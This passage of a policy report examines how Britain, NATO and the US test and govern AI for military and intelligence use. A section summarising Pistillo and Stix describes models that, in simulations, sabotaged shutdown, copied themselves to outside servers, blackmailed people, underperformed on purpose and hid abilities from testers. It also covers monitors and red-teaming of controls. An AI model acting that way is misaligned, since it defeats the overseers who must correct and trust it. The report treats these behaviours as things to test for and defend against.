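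Tests must cover all those conditions, including the extremes, and show that the software behaves safely outside them, for example in fog. The development team must keep separate data for training, testing during development and final verification, which a different team carries out. After each update, the development team must test old abilities as well as new ones, because a model that learns to recognise a new launcher may get worse at recognising an old one. It must also monitor performance once the system is in use.

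JSP 936 lets each project define its own performance targets instead of setting common ones, and it requires stronger evidence where failure would do more harm. A team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or software it replaces. That standard is sensible only if someone has counted the old method's mistakes.

Frontier models can't easily meet these rules. Teams must document the origin of all data used to train and test an AI system, which a buyer of ChatGPT or Gemini can't do because OpenAI and Google don't disclose all of it. Teams may depart from a requirement that a particular application can't meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. Those using commercial language models would probably have to rely on that exception.

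### What is known about British practice

*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the senior officers' first statements, is the fullest public account. By October 2025, 17 organisations had named an officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry called its progress "formative". All the officers who gave statements said the biggest problem was a shortage of qualified people, which the Pentagon's Responsible AI office also faces.

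The ministry also concludes that its governance "matches the level of AI activity". Readers can't check this, because the ministry doesn't give the number of AI systems, their risk grades or any test results. It promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list any. The senior officers don't test or certify systems themselves, so filling each post shows that someone is responsible, but not that anyone has checked the AI.

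Outside scrutiny has focused mostly on speed and skills. A House of Commons Defence Committee report urged the Ministry of Defence to become "more comfortable with risk-taking" and rapid development. The committee's 2025 inquiry also found that AI experts had little influence on buying decisions, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence 2025-26* (2026) gives an overview of funding, delivery and long-term planning, but the office doesn't seem to have published an audit of military AI.

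Ministers' answers to Parliament tend to describe policies without giving results. In September 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard wrote that the procurement agency's use of AI tools was "assured through Secure by Design", a security process, and followed ministry policy (Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment and Support* (2025)). He didn't mention any tests or error rates in that reply.

*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the ministry, responding to a freedom of information request, said it keeps no central record of such use and leaves staff to verify AI-generated information. This may comply with JSP 936, because users are responsible for checking the output of low-risk office tools. But without records, the ministry would struggle to learn how often staff miss an invented fact.

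Much less is public about AI for combat. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, databases and weapons, and planned to deliver the first parts in 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). Retired General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the government's 2025 defence review, told MPs that the web would support decisions such as ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes his evidence and announces a list of 26 British military AI programmes. The ministry refused to give Drone Wars any details of three Royal Air Force programmes, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

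The ministry's detailed toolkit for assessing ethical risk wasn't public in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards for defence teams. Outsiders could therefore read the five risk grades but not the full method for choosing between them.

### Britain's push for speed

In June 2026 Britain launched a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces and has £100 million. It works on intelligence analysis, military planning, the electromagnetic environment and drone swarms. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* states that the taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". It doesn't specify which controls, but says the taskforce will operate within "strict policies and assurance processes".

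The British exemptions resemble the waivers that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can grant. But Hegseth listed testing as a possible barrier, while the British government has promised to keep assurance. The strength of that promise depends on whether JSP 936's approvals count as "procedural controls".

At the same time, the government announced an AI Expert Advisory Group, which would build on the ministry's existing ethics panel. Drone Wars says the group will replace the panel and complains that the ministry prefers "experts" to ethics. The government says the group will include specialists in ethics as well as technology and operations. The existing panel had met ten times by October 2025 and reviewed draft policies and real cases, so a fair test of the new group is whether it will still review individual projects.

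In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff, defence leaders promised to make frontier models available at all levels of secrecy "as soon as possible", and wanted American help to get access to US models. They also planned to work with the government's AI Security Institute to "explore" ways of rapidly evaluating any model for any task. Britain could therefore have frontier models on secret networks before it has a quick way to test them.

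The ministry has a pilot test site, the AI Model Arena, which tries models in realistic missions and under attack. CSIS wants the ministry to make the site permanent, add facilities for secret work, and publish the minimum evidence required at each risk grade. Since April 2026, the ministry has aimed to buy software and AI within three months, whereas contracts worth over £20 million used to take six and a half years on average. Three months leaves time for a useful test if the team has its data and testers ready, but very little if it has to find them first.

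### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO bought its version of Maven on March 25, 2025. The system was for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations, according to the NATO Communications and Information Agency's announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The purchase came six months after NATO set out its requirements, and the command planned to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement on April 14 (Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*). NATO didn't disclose the price.

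An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called the pace of the acquisition "insane by defence standards". He said software normally takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is often out of date by then. NATO saved time by considering only one supplier, and a spokesperson told Janes that the system, Maven, was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. That is useful evidence that the software runs and that staff want it, but it doesn't show how often Maven misidentifies objects or how often its users notice.

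NATO's staff were still learning to use Maven after the purchase. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO exercises, was training selected staff so that it could include Maven in those exercises. A vice admiral told Janes that users were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Drone Wars, some US Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. People familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. NATO needs to agree in advance with Palantir and member states on who is responsible for data quality. Exercises would be a good place to test that arrangement, by planting old or false entries in the database.

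In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the Pentagon's five principles, with lawfulness added. According to JSP 936, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI that would let testers apply the principles. The standard was unfinished in November 2024, four months before NATO bought Maven. It is unclear whether NATO has since completed the standard, or what tests it ran on Maven before using the system.

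### One system, many national laws

NATO's 32 members share Maven but have different laws. Most have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets detailed rules on protecting civilians, but the United States hasn't. European members are also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments add their own rules of engagement, and some restrict how allies may use the intelligence they share.

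Suppose Maven helps staff put a bridge on a target list. One country's lawyers might approve the strike, while another's might forbid its pilots to carry it out because civilians also need the bridge. NATO can deal with this by letting each country refuse. But a country may have contributed the intelligence that put the bridge on the list, even if another country's aircraft destroys it. To decide well whether to refuse, every member would also need to know how accurate the software is and which data it used.

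Under JSP 936, a British senior officer must be satisfied that any foreign AI Britain uses meets British policy, and must have a statement of ethical assurance for it. It is unclear whether this covers British staff who use Maven at a NATO headquarters, or whether anyone has written such a statement. The UK Defence Journal reported that when Pollard was asked about Grok on American military networks, he said that how the Pentagon manages technology in its systems "is a matter for them". However, an error in an American system could reach British forces through a shared target list.

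The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it wouldn't apply to British forces anyway. The 23 NATO members in the EU can therefore each decide how to test a military AI system, who approves it, how closely people must supervise it and what to publish. The laws of war still apply, but they don't set accuracy thresholds for software. The exclusion wouldn't cover a police force that used military image-recognition software to find suspects.

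National rules will also have to allow for frequent updates. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, proposes adapting civilian engineering methods so that testers can certify changes in stages. The team expects to need until 2027–2029 to demonstrate this, two years or more after NATO began using Maven.

### Comparing the three

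| | Pentagon | Britain | NATO's Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named accountable person | An official accepts the security risk; commanders answer for lawful use | A senior officer in each organisation; the risk grade determines who approves | Unclear |
| Independent testing | An independent office for major weapons, with far fewer staff since 2025 | JSP 936 requires a separate verification team; no results seem to be public | Unclear |
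| Published audit | GAO's 2026 audit of Responsible AI | The ministry's own summary; apparently no outside audit of military AI | Apparently none |
| Vendor restrictions | The "any lawful use" clause overrides vendors' limits | Unclear; standard contract terms weren't written for training data or model weights | Contract terms not public |

Britain's rules assign responsibility most clearly, because they require someone to approve the remaining risk of each use of AI, not only the security of the network. The United States has published far better evidence about what officials do in practice. GAO asked officials about ten systems and reported where oversight was missing. Britain's main account is a ministry's assessment of itself, so Britain's shorter list of known problems may only reflect less outside scrutiny.

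The fight with Anthropic seems confined to the United States. Neither Britain nor NATO is known to have blacklisted an AI company for limiting the military use of its models. The dispute may still affect them, since Britain wants US frontier models and NATO relies on an American company for Maven. An ally that needs those models has little power to demand terms that the Pentagon has refused.

The ministry could publish more without exposing its weapons. A yearly table could show the number of AI systems it has at each risk grade, the number that a separate team has tested, and the number that officials have rejected or withdrawn, without naming any of the systems.

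## Proposals for testing models before national-security use

British and American rules both require tests of military AI, but they mostly leave each team to decide how much testing is enough. That decision is hard for the intelligence office with the summariser. Its staff need to know which failures to look for, how many summaries to check before they can send one to a commander unchecked, and whether the results still apply after the vendor releases a new version. Two papers from 2025 offer partial answers, and simple statistics show how much any test can prove.

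### Tests for deception and control

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) starts from two principles the Pentagon already has, reliability and governability. Pistillo and Stix draw on the work of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in more such testing.

The definition of reliability comes from the Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing. A model is reliable if, when people use it correctly, it does its job consistently and doesn't do "undesirable things". Governability, as in the Pentagon's ethical principles, means that staff can switch the model off if it misbehaves.

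A model can fail on both counts if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differ from what people intended. Misalignment can arise by accident in training, or because an insider or a foreign state tampered with the model. A model can also follow its developer's intentions and still conflict with the government's. For example, a developer might train a model to protect privacy, and an agency might then use it to gather intelligence. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar conflict as a reason to exclude Anthropic, whereas Pistillo and Stix treat such conflicts as something to test for.

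Pistillo and Stix's main concern is "scheming", in which a model pursues unintended goals and hides them or its true abilities. In controlled simulations, models have tried to sabotage their shutdown mechanism, tried to copy themselves to outside servers and used blackmail. In much of this research the experimenters gave the model a conflicting goal, though there is preliminary evidence of scheming without one. Pistillo and Stix accept that scheming by current models may pose no imminent danger. The experiments show what models can do in contrived situations, but they don't measure how often scheming would occur in ordinary office use.

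As far as Pistillo and Stix know, no test can prove that a model is reliable. They therefore propose something like a background check, in which evaluators look for evidence against the model. They want agencies to find out whether it will:

- disable the systems that oversee it
- copy its own weights to another server
- underperform on purpose
- sabotage a task
- secretly pass information to outsiders
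- game the measure that testers use to score it
- secretly gain access to restricted tools
- lie about facts or its own actions

Evaluators could test the summariser for deliberate underperformance by telling it, in a memo added to the reports it summarises, that the office will replace any model that scores too well. They would then check whether its scores fell.

Because these tests can miss things, Pistillo and Stix also want agencies to test the controls around the model. These controls might include monitoring the model's reasoning, limiting its access to files, and requiring a person to approve important actions. A team of experts tries to get around the controls, as a misaligned model might. The result means little unless the experts are at least as good at this as the model, which will become harder to ensure as models improve.

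Existing testers at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies would test the model. Developmental testers would start in a controlled environment, and operational testers would then repeat the tests in realistic conditions, beginning with low-stakes tasks and unclassified documents. If the model did something worrying, it would go back to the developmental testers.

Before testing, the agency would write down the failure rate it could accept, the number of tests to run and the access testers need. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because an office that sets its threshold after seeing the results, with a deadline approaching, can usually find a reason to accept them. But Pistillo and Stix admit that there isn't yet enough scientific basis to set a precise threshold for scheming.

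They also suggest a way to begin without waiting for new guidance. In 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through flexible agreements for prototypes. Such an agreement can lead to a larger production contract, but only after an official decides that the prototype has met its "success metrics". The Pentagon could make the test results part of those metrics, which would let it use its influence while it is greatest, before it depends on the model. This matters most for models that companies build specially for classified networks, because outside researchers will probably never get to test them.

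The proposal is narrower than the guidebook's definition of reliability. A summariser that leaves out the line identifying a building as a clinic isn't scheming, so it could pass all of these tests and still make that mistake regularly. An agency would therefore need ordinary accuracy tests as well.

### Judging the whole system

Browne and Bailey pay more attention to ordinary failures. Their five gates cover the model, the data, the organisation and the people using the system. They propose that an independent team, perhaps from the test community or CDAO, judge each system, because developers tend to be too optimistic about their own work. A serious weakness at one gate would normally stop a system from being used, but in an emergency commanders could still use it if they knew about the weakness and had a plan for dealing with it.

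Browne and Bailey's gate for human readiness fills a gap in Pistillo and Stix's tests, which concentrate on the model. They suggest measuring how many operators have qualified on the system and running simulations in which operators must respond correctly to the AI. For the summariser, testers could plant 20 false statements in a week's summaries and count how many the analysts caught. If they caught only five, the office would have to improve its checking or use a more accurate model.

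Browne and Bailey offer little guidance on testing a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. They want experts to try to provoke forbidden actions, but they wrote about narrow systems, for which concealment is less of a concern.

They would scale the process to the risk, with a light version for logistics software and the full version for autonomous weapons. They would also rerun automated tests whenever a model changes. For safety-critical functions, they expect testers to need thousands of test cases.

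### How many trials are enough

Suppose each summary independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error. The chance that *n* summaries in a row contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 summaries without a serious error would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An office that sees 3,000 summaries without a serious error can therefore rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 or worse with 95% confidence.

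The limit for *n* trials is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. It is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table assumes that a person takes ten minutes to check each summary.

| Trials with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
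| 30 | about 10% | 5 hours |
| 200 | 1.5% | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 hours |

These are the best cases because they assume that testers find no errors. If testers found one error, the office would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the claim that 3,000 error-free trials would have supported. Pistillo and Stix note that in some settings the acceptable error rate could be 0%, which no number of error-free trials can demonstrate.

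Whether one serious error in 1,000 is good enough depends on the job. An office that produces one summary a day would see a serious error about every three years. A targeting tool with the same error rate would have made about 13 serious errors over the 13,000 strikes that Kane and Chaudhry count in 38 days of the Iran war.

The office would also struggle to find 3,000 independent trials. At one summary a day, it would need more than eight years of old reports, and the oldest might describe different enemies and come from different sensors. It could instead run each of 100 days' reports through the model 30 times, but the 3,000 summaries would cover only 100 situations. If the model confuses military units with similar names, and no such pair appears in those 100 days, repeating the test won't reveal the problem.

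### What is known about current models

Published error rates vary widely with the task. In the April 2025 HalluLens benchmark, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, models made up answers to short factual questions and invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. Browne and Bailey, also writing in 2025, mention tests in which a model that looked up its facts in documents made things up only 0.1% of the time. The summariser also works from documents, so the lower figure is probably more relevant, but it doesn't measure how often a model leaves something out.

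Companies have since replaced the models in those tests with much better ones, but no 2026 error rate for summarising intelligence reports or checking target files is publicly known. Scores on public benchmarks can't substitute for one. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that most evaluations judge a model's outputs in controlled settings, not the effects of the whole system once people use it. A model with an excellent score can still do harm if a tired analyst passes on a rare bad answer.

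Test scores can also mislead if a model sometimes performs below its ability. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety tasks without disclosing it. This is a reason not to assume that a good score on one task will carry over to another, though it is not evidence that any model has underperformed on military work.

Testers should give a model equally difficult tasks with harmless and military purposes, and compare the scores. A model might, for example, summarise invented reports about a trade fair very well but do worse on reports that help plan a strike. An office could replace a model that refused openly, but it might never find out that a model was quietly doing a poor job.

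Models are also getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues. They cite METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, which concluded that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough by itself. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a good trial result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

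### Why old results expire

The 3,000 trials apply only to the model version tested. A new version may correct old mistakes and make new ones, so the office has to repeat the trials. If a vendor released a new version every two months, the office would need 18,000 clean trials a year to keep making the same claim about one task.

Old results are still useful for comparison. The office can give both versions the same reports and check any summaries that disagree on a fact. This quickly shows whether the new version is worse. It misses errors that both versions make, so it can't replace a fresh estimate of the error rate.

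The guarantee also fails if field conditions differ from the test. The calculation assumes that the model will see the same mix of reports in the field as in the trials. When a war begins, reports may arrive faster, in fragments and from unfamiliar places. If one report in ten is of a kind the testers never tried, and the model gets 5% of those wrong, its overall error rate rises to about six in 1,000, even if its rate on familiar reports is still one in 1,000.

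An enemy can make this worse by choosing the inputs. A foreign intelligence service that discovered which kind of false report fools the model would send that kind repeatedly. Testers can look for these weaknesses by attacking the model, but random trials can't rule out worse ones that a clever opponent might find.

### Testing within 30 days

The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models leaves about 22 working days. Three people working full-time could check 3,000 summaries in that time if the reports and the correct answers were ready on the first day. The rule therefore doesn't prevent a good test of one routine task. Testing ten tasks in the same period would take about 28 people. Showing that a targeting tool makes fewer than one error in 100,000 would take about 280 people, even at ten minutes a trial. Nobody could realistically demonstrate such a low rate that quickly, and the offices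 that would do the testing have been losing testers.

Automated tests can save much of this effort. Software could run thousands of summaries overnight and check whether each includes the facts an expert has marked as important. But the checking software also makes mistakes. If it catches a random 80% of errors, the office needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000. If it always misses one type of error, such as a change from "possible" to "confirmed", extra trials won't reveal it, so people would still have to check a sample by hand. The office would also have to replace the test questions regularly and keep them from vendors.

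A staged release would let the Pentagon meet its deadline without trusting the model with everything at once. On day 30, staff could start using the new version for unclassified documents, while an analyst checked every classified summary against its sources. If 100 offices each checked one summary a day, they would have 3,000 results from real work in a month. Pooling results this way would make much better use of the Pentagon's size than a separate small trial in each office. The offices would have to record errors in the same way and share them, which is difficult on classified networks.

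Monitoring can catch some of what the tests missed. Pistillo and Stix suggest using a weaker but more trusted model to flag suspicious outputs. Testers would save the flagged case and run thousands of simulations from that point to see what the model might have done next. The monitoring model can miss errors too, so the office should also pick a few summaries at random each week and have someone compare them with the original reports.

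These measures would make the 30-day deadline reasonable for drafting and summarising, where people can check the work, but not for every use. Deployment of targeting tools would be delayed until there was more evidence.

### What the government has ordered

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration directed the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and two Commerce Department bodies to refine the Pentagon's Responsible AI and generative AI frameworks, as Pistillo and Stix explain. It also directed them to publish an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, under those agencies' existing AI directive. The standard could settle how the office should test its summariser, but no public version seems to exist.

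President Trump's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary review of frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize the government to license models or block their release.

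A high score in this review means that a model is good at hacking, not that it is reliable. A model could complete the review without anyone finding out how often it misreads intelligence reports.

The government finished its voluntary AI testing framework by the August 1 deadline but didn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the testing metrics are also secret. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). By then, lawmakers had criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports.

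The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience of this kind of testing. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national-security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, Taft, notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models. This testing also mostly examines what a model could help someone do. CAISI's staff would be well placed to help write reliability tests, but they would need defence and intelligence staff to supply realistic tasks.

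Congress has come closer to requiring reliability tests. The defence act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team must write a department-wide framework with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the ethical principles. A separate task force must develop "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments and training. Another section calls for policies on testing standards in the intelligence agencies, covering the performance, safety and trustworthiness of AI in common uses. This section is the part of the act most relevant to the summariser.

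The fiscal 2027 bill could go further. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI into law, according to the committee's summary. It would include testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. The Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive those requirements once they were law. A shared record of incidents would also help with rare errors that a single office is unlikely to see twice.

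On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the text is titled, has sections on a repository for test data, regional test hubs and an alternative route for testing some programmes. Another section covers the operational test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". The office took those reports off its website in July.

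Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a separate bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report who can access their model weights, and any past cases of a model evading safeguards or taking unprompted actions. The companies would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill is mainly about security, but reports of strange behaviour would show testers what to look for.

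| Measure | Deadline | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' assurance standard | None known | None known | No public version known |
| Framework under the June 2 order | August 1, 2026 | "Subject to the availability of appropriations" | Finished in August; apparently unpublished |
| Assessment team and sandboxes in the 2026 defence act | Already past by August 2026 | No separate sum known | Not set up by August, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
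| 2027 defence bill | Depends on final passage | Depends on final passage | Negotiated text released December 8 |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Rules due 180 days after passage | None known | Proposed in October |

No measure in the table is known to have produced a public test result for a model in national-security use. The most practical step would be to set up and fund the assessment team, because it already has a legal mandate to write performance standards. The team could use Pistillo and Stix's tests to check for deception and Browne and Bailey's gates for everything else.

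### Speed and secrecy

Some in government and industry think even voluntary reviews take too long. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the June order on May 21 but withdrew it because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The draft allowed the government up to 90 days' access, while some industry officials wanted 14, the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reported. The final order set the period at 30 days as a compromise.

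The objection is partly valid. A model that is three months late may be out of date, and the old model it would replace makes mistakes too. If the new model makes half as many errors, each week of testing is another week in which analysts use the worse one. Agencies should therefore compare a new model with what staff use now rather than demand perfection.

But much of the delay comes from preparing the test. An agency can collect the old reports, write the correct answers and clear the testers before a new model exists, then use the same materials for several vendors. It could also start testing before the model's public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days' access under the June order, and the Pentagon took another 30 days after release, testers would have at least 60 days without delaying anyone. The developer would have to agree to this, because the order lets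 the two sides restrict how the government uses the model. Early testing would also be possible only for models capable enough at hacking to be covered by the order.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because an intelligence agency's test questions could reveal whom it is watching, and a company that shares an unreleased model risks a leak of its most valuable property. To reassure companies, the June order includes protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider risk. Pistillo and Stix would protect government secrets by testing a model on unclassified documents first and giving it sensitive ones only if it does well.

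Companies also have a reason not to disclose their models' faults. Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain that a firm documenting its weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and potential plaintiffs a list of them, while a rival that discloses little avoids that risk. Banks and Gillibrand's bill would reduce this disadvantage by making every large contractor report the same things to the Pentagon.

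There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since publishing them would help enemies and vendors who wanted to train for the test, but those reasons don't apply to every result. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. For a common task such as summarising reports, an agency could publish the number of trials, the number of serious errors and the date of the test, without naming the reports or the office. If publishing those figures would help an enemy, the agency could give them to the intelligence committees in Congress instead.
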